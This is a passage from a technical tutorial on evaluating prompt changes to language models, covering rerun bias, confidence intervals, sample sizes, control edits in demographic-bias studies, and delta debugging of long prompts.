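The one-rerun mistake also happens on a larger scale, when a team collects the failed cases, changes the prompt and reruns only those. Suppose the shredder company sends 1,000 different customer questions to the assistant, once each. The assistant always omits the warning for 100 of the questions and omits it 20% of the time for the other 900. On average, 100 + 180 = 280 replies will omit it.

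The team adds a useless line to the prompt and reruns the 280 questions. The 100 questions that always fail do so again, and so do about 36 of the other 180. The failure rate in this batch drops from 100% to 49%, although the assistant is no better. If the team had also rerun the 720 questions that passed the first time, about 144 of them would have failed, bringing the total back to 280.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A question gets into the batch partly because it tends to cause failures and partly through bad luck, and the bad luck usually doesn't repeat itself. If p is the failure rate of an individual question, the expected failure rate of the selected questions on a rerun is

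E[p²] / E[p]

where each average is over all the questions. Here it is 0.136/0.28, or about 49%. It equals 100% only if every question that ever fails always fails.

Agents often succeed at a task on one run and fail it on another. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on 73 aircraft emergency tasks, three times each. In 268 of the 876 combinations of model and task (30.6%), the three runs included both a success and a failure. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the required steps missed in a failed run were carried out in at least one of the other two runs. An engineer who edited the prompt after such an omission would often have seen the missing step reappear even if the edit had no effect.

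The solution is to rerun the 280 questions under both the old prompt and the new one, and leave the original failures out of both counts. The model would then fail about 49% of the time under each prompt, and the team would see that the new line had no effect. When a single failure starts an investigation, that failure should also be left out of the count. If the evaluator reruns the input nine times and sees two more failures, her estimate of the failure rate is 2/9, not 3/10.

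Another way to avoid the problem is to rerun every request, as the engineer who tested Kimi K2 on vLLM did with all 4,000. In either case, alternating between the two prompts during the same period is best. Otherwise a server fault, like the misrouted requests at Anthropic, could affect one prompt's results more than the other's.

### How many runs are enough

The shredder evaluator ran a fixed number of tests and counted all of them, so her 60 failures in 200 runs give a fair estimate of the failure rate with the new line. To show how uncertain the estimate is, she can calculate a Wilson interval, which Shah also uses for failure rates. If p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

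[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For 60 failures in 200 runs, this gives an interval of about 24% to 37%. If she repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals she calculated this way would contain the true rate. The table shows the interval for the same observed rate with different numbers of runs.

| Failures | Runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 11% to 60% |
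| 15 | 50 | 19% to 44% |
| 60 | 200 | 24% to 37% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 27% to 33% |

Wilson's interval also gives a sensible range when there are no failures, unlike the simplest textbook interval. If all ten replies after an edit are good, the interval still includes failure rates up to 28%, so those replies don't show that the edit solved a problem that used to occur 30% of the time.

The evaluator also needs to decide how many runs to do under the old prompt. The answer depends on the smallest difference she wants to be able to detect. For failure rates p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation for the number of runs in each arm is

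n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so if the prompts had equal failure rates, she would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so she would detect a real difference of the chosen size 80% of the time. She needs about 118 runs of each prompt to tell a 30% failure rate from 15%, and about 1,250 to tell 30% from 25%, because the required number grows rapidly as the difference shrinks. She should choose the number in advance, since stopping as soon as the results look convincing produces more false alarms.

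Suppose she does 200 fresh runs under each prompt, and 60 fail with the line and 30 without it. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 23. This is good evidence that the line raises the failure rate for this customer's question.

### Repeating one prompt or testing many

All 400 of those runs used the same message about a paper jam, and running it another 4,000 times would reveal little more about customers with other questions. To find out what the line does for customers in general, the evaluator needs a sample of their questions.

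Performance can vary a lot between versions of what looks like the same task, and repeating a single version won't reveal this. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on ten versions of each type of office task, keeping the operation the same but changing the records and values. With Claude Opus 4.6, one type of agent succeeded 78.7% of the time but handled all ten versions of only 40.6% of the task types.

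When an evaluation runs each of many prompts several times, the runs are not independent evidence about prompts in general. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 tasks that involve operating a computer. The model completed 42 tasks in all five runs and two tasks in four of the five, and it never completed the other six. It succeeded in 218 of 250 runs (87.2%), but 30 of the 32 failures came from those six tasks.

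If the evaluator treats the 250 runs as independent, the standard error, which measures the typical error in an estimate, is 2.1 percentage points. This is too small for predicting performance on similar tasks, because another sample of 50 might easily contain three impossible tasks or nine. She can correct for this by clustering the errors by task. The simplest way is to calculate a success rate for each task and treat those 50 rates as the data. This gives a standard error of 4.6 points, about what she would get from 52 single runs on 52 different tasks. If she cares only about these 50 tasks, the standard error is about 0.6 points, because the repeated runs give a very precise estimate of the average.

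With m prompts and k runs of each, the variance of the estimated average (the square of its standard error) is

σ²_between / m + σ²_within / (mk)

The first term reflects differences between prompts, and the second reflects chance variation between runs of the same prompt. Adding prompts shrinks both terms, while adding repetitions shrinks only the second. Repetitions still help when runs of the same prompt vary a lot. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), where agents try to rebuild a circuit after experimenting on its pins, GPT-6 Astra's scores on two attempts at the same task differed by 15.4 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 16.0.

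To test the line about 50 words across many questions, the evaluator should run each question under both system prompts and, for each question, subtract one failure rate from the other. This removes the variation in difficulty between questions, and she can calculate the standard error from how much the differences in failure rate vary. With 40 questions, each run five times per prompt, she has 40 differences to analyse rather than 400 independent outcomes.

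## Designing a swap and its control

The evaluator can compare two failure rates to see whether one prompt fails more often than the other. How far she can attribute the difference to the line about 50 words depends on how she made the second prompt. Deleting the line removes an instruction, but it also shortens the prompt and, if the line came last, leaves a different sentence at the end.

### The steps

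1. State the contrast. Write out both inputs in full before running anything.
2. Fix the definition of failure, and apply the same grader to every arm (each version of the input under test). If people grade the replies, don't tell them which arm a reply came from.
3. Choose whether to remove the suspected part, replace it, or insert it somewhere else.
4. Hold the rest fixed, including the model version, sampling settings, customer message, tools and serving company. Then compare the token IDs of the two inputs. Only the intended tokens should differ, but a deletion can leave a blank line behind, and a system prompt that contains today's date changes overnight.
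5. Interleave the arms, by alternating them or running them in random order.
6. Add a control edit, which changes about as much text as the edit of interest but should not affect the outcome.

She should also settle the number of runs per arm in advance, using the formula in the previous section.

### What each kind of swap tests

Removing a part from a failing input tests whether the part was necessary for the failure in that input, and inserting it into a passing input tests whether it is sufficient to cause the failure there. Most inputs fail some of the time, so the evaluator checks whether the failure rate falls after the removal or rises after the insertion.

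For the shredder company, removing the line from the new prompt gives the old prompt, and inserting it into the old prompt gives the new one. Both swaps compare the same two inputs, so one experiment covers both. The two swaps can have different results when the passing prompt differs from the failing one by more than the line. Suppose the company also sells laminators, and its laminator assistant almost always tells customers to unplug the machine. If that assistant still does so after the company adds the line to its prompt, the line is not enough to cause omissions there, even though removing it from the shredder prompt reduces them. The next section covers the possibility that the line causes omissions only in combination with something else in the shredder prompt.

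Sometimes the suspected cause is a missing element, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn in the Kimi K2 prompts. The test is then to insert it and see whether failures become less frequent.

Replacing the part tests it against a specific alternative and can keep the prompt the same length. The alternative might be something the company would consider using, such as a 150-word limit, or an innocuous sentence that serves as a control edit.

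### The shredder test with three arms

The evaluator runs three system prompts 200 times each, in random order, with the same customer message. In the third prompt, "Our head office is in Leeds" replaces the line that mentions 50 words. She has checked that the two sentences have the same number of tokens.

| System prompt | Failures in 200 runs | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| With "Keep replies under 50 words" | 60 | 30% |
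| With the line removed | 30 | 15% |
| With "Our head office is in Leeds" instead | 32 | 16% |

For two arms with n runs each, the 95% interval for the difference in failure rates is approximately

p̂₁ − p̂₂ ± 1.96 × √( [ p̂₁(1 − p̂₁) + p̂₂(1 − p̂₂) ] / n )

For the first two prompts, this is 0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.041, which gives the interval reported in the previous section, about 7 to 23 percentage points.

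If the company only has to decide whether to keep the line, it can stop there, since it will use one of those two prompts. The third arm helps explain the difference by replacing the line with a sentence of the same length about Leeds. If any extra sentence in that position distracted the model from the instruction about unplugging, this arm should also have produced about 60 omissions, but it produced 32. The line about 50 words raises the failure rate by 14 points compared with the sentence about Leeds (95% interval 6 to 22), so its effect depends on its content.

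The sentence about Leeds might still have a small effect. The failure rate with it is 1 point higher than with no added line, with an interval from about −6 to 8. The Leeds sentence is also a statement, whereas the line about 50 words is an instruction, so perhaps any added instruction would compete with the one about unplugging. A stricter control would be another instruction that should not matter, such as "Use British spelling in replies".

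### Why every edit is a compound treatment

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that this problem affects every edit to a prompt, because each edit is a compound treatment, which changes other things along with the feature of interest. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a patient's gender affects a model's medical advice can't change the gender without changing words, and the new words may be rarer or split into tokens differently. She could also make the change in several ways, such as replacing "male" with "female" or changing only the pronouns, and these versions may have different effects.

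In causal inference, "treatment variation irrelevance" is the assumption that all versions of a treatment have the same effect. If the assumption is false, there is no single effect of gender. The contrast between two exact prompts is still well defined, but the researcher may not be able to attribute the difference to gender as such.

Yang and colleagues list three ways to handle a treatment that has several versions. A researcher can define the treatment so narrowly that its versions no longer matter, try many versions and see whether the effect is stable, or look for conditions under which an average effect across versions is meaningful. They use a form of the third approach, testing whether the edit of interest changes the output more than an edit that leaves the meaning alone. Their main control is a paraphrase that changes the same share of tokens as the edit of interest. They also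 use a simpler control, an irrelevant sentence placed before the prompt.

An experiment on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, shows that without a control, a model's sensitivity to rewording can look like gender bias. Yang and colleagues selected 919 questions about diagnosis in which the patient's gender should not matter, and swapped all the gendered words. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions. As a control, they had GPT-5.2 reword a randomly chosen sentence in each original question, and the model changed its answer to 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions and could easily arise by chance (p = 0.27).

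A DeepSeek-R1 model with 70 billion parameters, by contrast, changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase (p = 0.04). This is some evidence that gender affected the larger model's answers, but the 7.4% alone would greatly overstate the effect.

### Measuring how much the output changed

The figures for MedQA are flip rates. For N prompts, where pᵢ is a prompt, pᵢ′ is its edited version and a(p) is the model's answer to p,

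flip rate = (number of prompts with a(pᵢ) ≠ a(pᵢ′)) / N

The flip rate is different from the change in the failure rate. If an edit turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones, it causes 20 flips but leaves the failure rate the same. Flip rates also include chance variation. Suppose the shredder assistant omits the warning 30% of the time under each of two prompts, and the evaluator compares one reply from each. The two replies will disagree 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time, even though the prompts are equally good.

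A flip rate also misses changes in probability that don't alter the answer. If a model has to choose from a fixed set of options and its probabilities are available, the researcher can use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) instead. Let P(k) and Q(k) be the probabilities of option k before and after the edit, and let M(k) be their average. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σₖ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σₖ Q(k) log₂[Q(k)/M(k)]

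The JSD is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no option in common. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the most probable answer doesn't change, but the JSD is 0.021. If it falls from 51% to 49%, the answer flips, but the JSD is only 0.0003. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, the JSD detected moderate effects far more reliably than flip rates did.

To compare an edit with its control, they use a paired test. For each prompt they calculate

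Δᵢ = JSD(original, edit of interest) − JSD(original, control edit)

and then test whether the average of Δᵢ is greater than zero, using

t = Δ̄ / (s/√N)

where Δ̄ is the average and s is the standard deviation of the differences. Pairing helps because almost any edit changes the answer to some prompts, while others hardly react to anything. Subtracting one divergence from the other removes much of this variation.

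Each flip rate is a single number for the whole set of prompts, so they test the difference between the two rates by bootstrapping. They draw N prompts at random, allowing repeats and keeping each prompt's two edits together, then recalculate the difference. They repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the difference is zero or negative.

### Effects that a paraphrase can match

Yang and colleagues used these methods to recheck MedPerturb, which had reported that gender and writing style influenced models' treatment decisions more than they influenced human experts'. The study contains 100 patient descriptions. For each one, a model decides whether the patient can manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they need resources such as laboratory tests.

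The researchers tested two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Their four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added expressions of uncertainty such as "maybe", or made the language more colourful with exclamations and words such as "really". They compared each edit with the paraphrases across three decisions, both models and five measures of change, making 120 comparisons. To limit false alarms, they required a p-value below 0.05/12, or about 0.004, within each group of 12 comparisons.

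Only 5 of the 120 tests were significant. All five involved colourful language and the smaller model, on the decisions about managing at home and visiting a clinic. They are different measurements of the same two effects, so they are weaker evidence than five separate findings. None of the tests involving gender was significant.

A larger control edit can change more of a model's decisions. Paraphrasing 5% of the tokens in each description changed the smaller model's decision about managing at home for 6% of the patients, and paraphrasing 60% changed it for 14%. For decisions about clinic visits, the share rose from 5% to 13%. Comparing a heavy edit with a light control can therefore make the heavy edit's content seem important when it has no special effect.

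The simpler control added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." to the start of each description. Colourful language changed the larger model's decisions about managing at home 10 percentage points more often than this sentence did, but only 2 points more often than the paraphrases did. The colourful versions changed more than half of the tokens in a typical description, so the added sentence was too small a change to serve as a control.

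Even the paraphrases sometimes changed too few tokens. For edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the target, and the rest fell short. This makes it easier for an edit to beat its control, so the effect of colourful language on the smaller model may be slightly exaggerated. The shortfall can't explain the lack of significant results for gender, because 196 of the 200 paraphrases for gender edits were within the target range.

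Rerunning the unchanged prompt is a weaker control than paraphrasing it, because a rerun measures only chance variation. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to every version of each prompt and tested whether answers to the edited prompt differed from answers to the original by more than chance. They found a difference in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, decision and model, but in 12 of those 14 the edit did not have a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase. They caution that the paraphrase test is more demanding and uses different statistics, so the change of control may not account for all 12. Still, an evaluator who only reruns the original prompt is likely to attribute too many changes to the feature she meant to test.

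The effects of the edit and its control should also be compared directly. Yang and colleagues repeated an older study of pain treatment, in which GPT-2 Large had treated patients of different races differently. They found 5 significant differences between demographic groups, and in 4 of them a paraphrase also had a significant effect. This casts doubt on race as the explanation, but two significant effects can differ in size. For the same reason, the shredder evaluator should calculate the 14-point difference between her first and third arms, not just note that the control had no significant effect.

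### Checking that the control is fair

A control that changes the output too much could hide real effects. To check for this, Yang and colleagues ran a positive control, a test almost certain to show an effect. They swapped the gender in the medical descriptions and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller Llama model changed its answer 87% of the time and the larger one 96%. These rates were 84 and 96 percentage points higher than after a paraphrase.

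They also ran a negative control, making each patient a year older, which should have had no effect, and asking the same question about gender. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant difference from a paraphrase, and the fifth was barely significant (p = 0.046). One such result among five tests is not surprising. The method can therefore detect very strong effects and rarely raises false alarms, but these tests don't show whether it would detect a weak effect of gender on treatment advice.

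Paraphrases can change the meaning of the input. In the experiment, one paraphrase changed a patient's "somewhat intense ache" after sneezing to a "fairly intense ache", which a doctor might take slightly more seriously. If a paraphrase gives the model a good reason to change its advice, the control measures more than sensitivity to wording, and a real effect of gender has to be larger to be detected. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they interpret a null result as a failure to distinguish the edit from the control, not as proof that gender has no effect.

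Small samples are another reason for caution. If the shredder evaluator had run each prompt 20 times and seen 6 failures with the line and 3 without it, the difference would still be 15 points, but the confidence interval would run from about −10 to 40 points. That result is not significant, but it is compatible with a large effect. Before she concludes that an edit doesn't matter, she should check that the interval excludes any effect large enough to matter to the company.

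### The direction of the changes

An edit can have a real effect without causing more flips than a paraphrase. For example, paraphrases may push some answers one way and some the other, while a gender swap pushes them all slightly in the same direction. Measures of the size of the change, such as the flip rate and the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), don't distinguish between these patterns.

Yang and colleagues used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies, to test whether swapping a person's gender shifted a model's answers in a consistent direction. They asked Qwen3-32B to identify the person's profession in 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, a difference of about 31 biographies. Judged by this figure alone, the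 model might seem practically unbiased.

They then calculated the log-odds of "professor", the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of "nurse". If Lᵢ is the log-odds for biography i, the model they fitted was

Lᵢ(gender swapped) − Lᵢ(paraphrased) = β dᵢ + εᵢ

where dᵢ is 1 if the swap turned a man into a woman and −1 if it turned a woman into a man, and εᵢ is the remaining variation. The estimate of β was about −0.49. Making the subject a woman therefore multiplied the odds of "professor" by e⁻⁰·⁴⁹, or about 0.61. The effect was extremely unlikely to be chance, with a p-value far below 10⁻²⁰. It rarely changed an answer because the model was usually very confident, with log-odds that had a standard deviation of 15 to 20.

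The distinction also affects how to read their results on DiscrimEval, a set of 70 scenarios about important decisions, such as whether to approve someone's request. Changing the race of a white 60-year-old man to Black raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. None of the 14 demographic changes they tested had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase. But these tests compared only the sizes of the effects, so they could have missed a consistent preference for one group that was no larger than the typical effect of a paraphrase.

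### When the model hides its probabilities

Many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities needed for the JSD, and in a long reply the probability of the first token means little. Neither problem affects the shredder test, which only counts graded failures. Testing whether an edit changed open-ended replies is harder when the evaluator has no clear rule for failure.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a test that needs only the model's replies. The evaluator collects k replies to the original prompt and k to the edited one. A separate program, an embedding model, converts each reply into a list of numbers, so that replies with similar meanings get similar lists. She uses these lists to calculate how similar the replies to the original prompt are to each other, and how similar they are to the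 replies to the edited prompt. If the edit had no effect, the two sets of similarities should be alike. The test measures how much they differ with a number, T.

To find out whether T is larger than chance would produce, she mixes all 2k replies together, divides them at random into two groups of k and recalculates T. After repeating this B times, she calculates

p = (1 + number of shuffles with T at least as large as the original) / (1 + B)

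For example, if 9 of 999 shuffles give a T at least as large as the original, p is 0.01. Shuffling takes little compute because it doesn't require any more replies from the model.

As Rauba and colleagues point out, a non-significant result means only that the chosen similarity measure detected no change. In the shredder company's case, two long replies about a paper jam may have almost identical embeddings even if only one of them tells the customer to unplug the machine. A significant result rules out only chance, so the evaluator would still need to apply the same test to a control edit and compare the two values of T.

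### Splitting a bundled edit

If an edit combines changes that a researcher can make separately, she can test each one on its own. Young and Matthews did this in their study of urgency ratings for emergency patients. Their main swap turned "Keisha, 59-year-old female" into "DeShawn, 59-year-old male" and kept the symptoms, vital signs and medication the same. This changed both the name and the gender, so they added a swap for each. The gender-only swap produced "Keisha, 59-year-old male". The name-only swap replaced Keisha with Aaliyah, another name from their list for Black women.

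They ran these swaps on 9,346 descriptions with two models that had tended to rate women as less urgent than men. The table gives the flip rate and the direction ratio, which is the number of flips that gave the woman the less urgent rating divided by the number that gave it to the man. A ratio of 1 means women and men got the less urgent rating equally often in these flips.

| What changed | DeepSeek-V3.1 flips | DeepSeek-V3.1 ratio | Gemini 3 Flash flips | Gemini 3 Flash ratio |
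|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and gender | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| Gender only | 11.0% | 1.57 | 19.2% | 1.00 |
| Name only | 9.9% | 1.02 | 18.5% | 0.82 |

For DeepSeek, the name-only swap works as a control edit. Replacing one woman's name with another should not affect her urgency rating, and the flips it caused were evenly balanced. Gender is the same in both versions, so the ratio in that row can't measure gender bias. The gender-only swap caused only slightly more flips, but they went against women much more often than against men. As with the biographies, comparing flip rates alone would have missed most of the effect.

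The ratio was even higher when the name changed along with the gender, perhaps because a matching name reinforces the gender. The gender-only swap also changes more than gender, because it creates a man called Keisha, and this unusual combination of name and gender might itself affect the rating.

Young and Matthews ran a test-retest control (the repeated ratings described in the previous section) on only one of their five models, Gemini. For the other four, another of their experiments seems to serve the same purpose. They removed the name, gender and age from both versions of each description and replaced the pronouns with "they". The two versions should then have been identical, since they had differed only in name and gender, so any remaining flips would be due to chance.

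Gemini's flip rate in that experiment was 0.5%, close to its test-retest result of 0.4%. DeepSeek's was 11.9%, almost the same as after the full swap, but its ratio was 1.00. If chance has a similar effect on the complete descriptions, about as many of DeepSeek's ratings would have changed without any swap. The evidence that gender affected the ratings is that the changes after the full swap went mostly against women.

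This also casts doubt on one of the study's main conclusions. Young and Matthews had decided in advance to attribute flip rates below 5% to chance, and they concluded that all five models were sensitive to gender because all five had higher rates. But Mistral Small 3.2 had a flip rate of 12.7% after the full swap and 13.5% with the identifying details removed, and Nemotron 3 Super had rates of 43.8% and 63.5%. A threshold of 5% was apparently too low for these models, and each model needed its own test-retest control.

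Gemini's results in the table are harder to interpret. Changing only the name or only the gender caused more flips than changing both, and neither change alone reproduced the bias against women. Young and Matthews suggest that the bias comes from the combination of name and gender. However, the full swap ran on one service, Ollama Cloud, and the two partial swaps ran on another, OpenRouter. The number of outputs Young and Matthews report for the partial swaps and a third edit is too small to include new runs of the original descriptions, so they seem to have compared edited descriptions on OpenRouter with originals on Ollama Cloud.

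If the originals ran on a different service from the edited versions, each comparison changed the service as well as the words. This could explain why all three edits, including one that removed the name and gender but kept the age, had flip rates between 18% and 19.2%. Rerunning the originals on OpenRouter, interleaved with the edited versions, would have removed the problem. DeepSeek's results don't have this weakness, because all its runs used Ollama Cloud.

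### Several versions of the same edit

Even a swap with a good control tests only one way of making a change. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of indicating a user's race to a model: stating it in a note, giving the user a first name common among people of that race, adding an earlier conversation with someone of that race, and rewriting the request in African American Vernacular English. The requests were for advice about health, salaries and the law, and race should not have affected the answers.

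Three models and three kinds of advice made nine combinations. In eight of them, at least two of these cues produced opposite results for which racial group got the higher outcome, such as a higher recommended salary, and their 95% intervals did not overlap. A study with a single cue would have disagreed with the direction that most cues indicated 32% of the time.

Each cue changed more than the apparent race of the user. For example, the earlier conversations raised the reading level of the prompts, while the dialect lowered it. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from the dialect when asked to guess. Yet the dialect affected its answers more than it affected the other models' answers, so OLMo 2 was probably responding to the wording rather than to race.

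Adding more examples of the same kind of cue would not have revealed these disagreements. Tonneau and colleagues used three lists of names with little overlap, and the resulting changes in the answers were almost perfectly correlated. They recommend using different kinds of cue and reporting the result for each, along with the range.

To apply this advice, the shredder evaluator can test "Be brief" and "Answer in no more than three sentences" as well as the original line, comparing each with an innocuous replacement of the same length. If all three raise the omission rate, she has good evidence that asking for short replies makes the assistant leave out the warning when a customer asks this question. If only the original line does, she should limit her conclusion to that wording.

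## Finding the responsible part of a long input

The shredder evaluator knew which line to suspect because the company had just added it. When a prompt is long and nobody has changed it recently, an evaluator has to search for the responsible part, which may cause failures only in combination with another part. Even a recent change can be hard to identify as the cause, as Anthropic found in April 2026 with a line similar to the shredder company's.

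### The length limits in Claude Code

On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, "unless the task requires more detail". According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline on the evaluations it ran. While investigating users' complaints, its engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect (ablation) and used a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limits on 20 April.

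The company had been investigating complaints since early March, and it traced them to three separate changes.

| Change | In effect | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

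A rendering check could have caught the bug. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the software deleted it again on every later turn. The length limits would have passed the check because the model received them as Anthropic wrote them.

The bug and the lower reasoning effort overlapped for 12 days, and both had ended before the length limits took effect. But Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on the same day as the limits, so anyone who switched to it got a new model and a new prompt together. Comparing complaints from before and after 16 April could not separate the effects of the model and the prompt. The ablation isolated the prompt's effect by changing the prompt and keeping the model the same.

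The weeks of testing probably missed the effect partly because the evaluations were too narrow, since even the broader set showed the drop on only one evaluation. A small drop is also hard to detect. If the limits reduced a success rate from 80% to 77%, detecting the drop with 80% power would take about 2,900 runs of each prompt, according to the formula for comparing two failure rates. An evaluation with 500 tasks, run once under each prompt, would detect it only about a fifth of the time.

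Another possible reason is that the limits do harm only alongside other changes to the prompt, in which case testing them in the old prompt would show no harm. Anthropic blames the limits "in combination with other prompt changes", but doesn't say whether its first tests used the old prompt.

The 3% drop could also be due to chance. Anthropic gives no margin of error and doesn't say how many evaluations it ran, and among many evaluations, one is likely to show a small drop by chance. That explanation is less likely because two models showed the drop. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) offers weaker support. It describes a user who got better results with a script written to counteract five of the model's bad habits, and it treats this as confirmation that the limits did harm. But the script also targeted several other instructions and habits, so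 its success can't confirm the effect of one line.

### Delta debugging

Removing lines one at a time takes as many tests as there are lines, and it can miss lines that act together. Programmers have long had a more systematic method called delta debugging. *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* (Hildebrandt and Zeller, 2000) used it to shorten bug reports. In one case, the Mozilla web browser crashed after 95 user actions, and the method found 3 that were enough to crash it.

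The method needs an input that fails and a much smaller one that doesn't. It then works as follows:

1. Split the failing input into two parts of about equal size.
2. Test each part on its own. If one fails, discard everything else and go back to step 1 with that part.
3. If no part fails on its own, test the complements, each of which is the whole input minus one part. If a complement fails, discard the missing part and repeat from step 2 with the remaining parts.
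4. If no complement fails either, split the input into twice as many parts and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when each part is a single segment and removing any one of them ends the failure.

Suppose the shredder prompt has eight segments besides the instruction to warn customers. For one customer question, the assistant always omits the warning when the prompt contains both segment 2, "Answer only what the customer asked", and segment 7, "Keep replies under 50 words", and never omits it otherwise. The table shows the search without repeats of earlier tests.

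| Test | Segments in the prompt | Warning omitted? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | No | |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | No | Split into four pairs |
| 3–6 | Each pair on its own | No | Test the complements |
| 7 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | No | |
| 8 | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Yes | Discard 3 and 4 |
| 9 | 1, 2, 7, 8 | Yes | Discard 5 and 6, then split into single segments |
| 10–13 | 1, 2, 7 and 8, each on its own | No | Test the complements |
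| 14 | 2, 7, 8 | Yes | Discard 1 |
| 15 | 2, 8 | No | |
| 16 | 2, 7 | Yes | Discard 8 and stop |

The instruction to warn customers stays in the prompt throughout the search. If the search could delete it, the search would probably end with a prompt that fails only because it doesn't ask for a warning. This is why the method requires the smallest input to pass.

If segment 7 had been enough by itself, the search would have taken only five tests. Hildebrandt and Zeller show that when a single one of n segments always causes the failure, the method needs at most 2 log₂ n tests. In the worst case, it needs n² + 3n tests. For 512 segments, these limits are 18 and 263,680 tests.

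The segments should be whole instructions or paragraphs. When Hildebrandt and Zeller removed single characters from a computer program that crashed a compiler, most of the shortened versions were invalid, and the compiler rejected them. But a language model will usually respond to a garbled prompt, and the garbling itself may cause a failure.

Delta debugging finds one set of segments that is enough to produce the failure, but there may be others. Suppose segments 2 and 7 were each enough alone. The evaluator would test segments 1 to 4 first, see the failure, discard segments 5 to 8 and eventually report only segment 2. If the company then deleted segment 2, the assistant would still omit the warning because of segment 7. After a fix, the evaluator should test the whole corrected prompt and search again if the failure remains.

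The search should also use the model that failed. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) applied delta debugging to a prompt that worked, removing as much of its worked examples as possible without changing the output on two test cases. The share of characters removed ranged from 38% to 87% across six models and two temperatures. A segment that is necessary for one model can thus be unnecessary for another, and the same may be true of segments that cause failures.

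### Searching when failures are random

The search above assumes that each version of the prompt either always fails or never does. Suppose instead that the failure rate is 30% with both segments and 15% otherwise. None of the first six tests includes both segments, but each has a 15% chance of producing an omission. If the evaluator runs each test once, the probability that at least one produces an omission is 1 − 0.85⁶, or 62%. She would then wrongly discard at least one of the two responsible segments.

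Repeating each test reduces this risk. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) ran each shortened input 30 times and used Fisher's exact test, a test for small counts, to compare its failure rate with the original's. They tested a program that assigns elevators to passengers and a small robot that follows a track, both of which can behave differently on the same input.

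They also tried a version meant to be faster, which runs a shortened input once and continues shortening it if the failure appears. If the failure doesn't appear, it does the 30 runs, and it does them again before accepting a final answer. If either set of 30 runs shows that the failure has gone, it returns to a longer input. This version had a lower median running time in all six elevator scenarios, though the difference was statistically significant in only two. It is less suitable for the shredder prompt, where a single omission is weak evidence that a responsible segment is still present.

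Thirty runs would also be too few, because they would detect a fall in the failure rate from 30% to 15% less than a third of the time. If the evaluator kept every shortened prompt whose failure rate was not significantly lower than the original's, she would usually discard the responsible segments.

A whole search needs more than the 118 runs per prompt that give a single test 80% power. Twelve of the 16 tests in the table lack at least one responsible segment, and in each she has to detect the lower failure rate. If the errors are independent, she will get all twelve right with probability 0.8¹², or about 7%. To raise this to 80%, she needs about 98% power in each test, which takes about 246 runs per prompt, or more than 4,000 in total.

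Clapp, Bastani and colleagues (2016) faced a similar problem in *Minimizing GUI Event Traces*, where they shortened sequences of taps that open a particular screen in a phone app. They accepted a shorter sequence only if it worked in at least 18 of 20 runs. Given how reliable such sequences tended to be, they could be more than 95% confident that a sequence that passed would work at least 85% of the time. After 20 such checks, however, the simplest lower bound on the chance that every decision was correct was only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so they ran one more independent check on the final sequence.

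After the search, the shredder evaluator should rerun the full prompt with and without the segments she found. She should estimate their effect from only the new runs, because she used the earlier ones to choose the segments.

### Starting from the segments a model cites

The search takes less computation if it starts with fewer segments. In *Delta Debugging for LLM-integrated Systems*, Zhu, Mansur and colleagues (2026) used the model to narrow the list. They wrapped each sentence or paragraph in a unique label, which they call a semantic marker, and told the model to cite the labels in its reasoning. They then ran delta debugging on only the cited segments.

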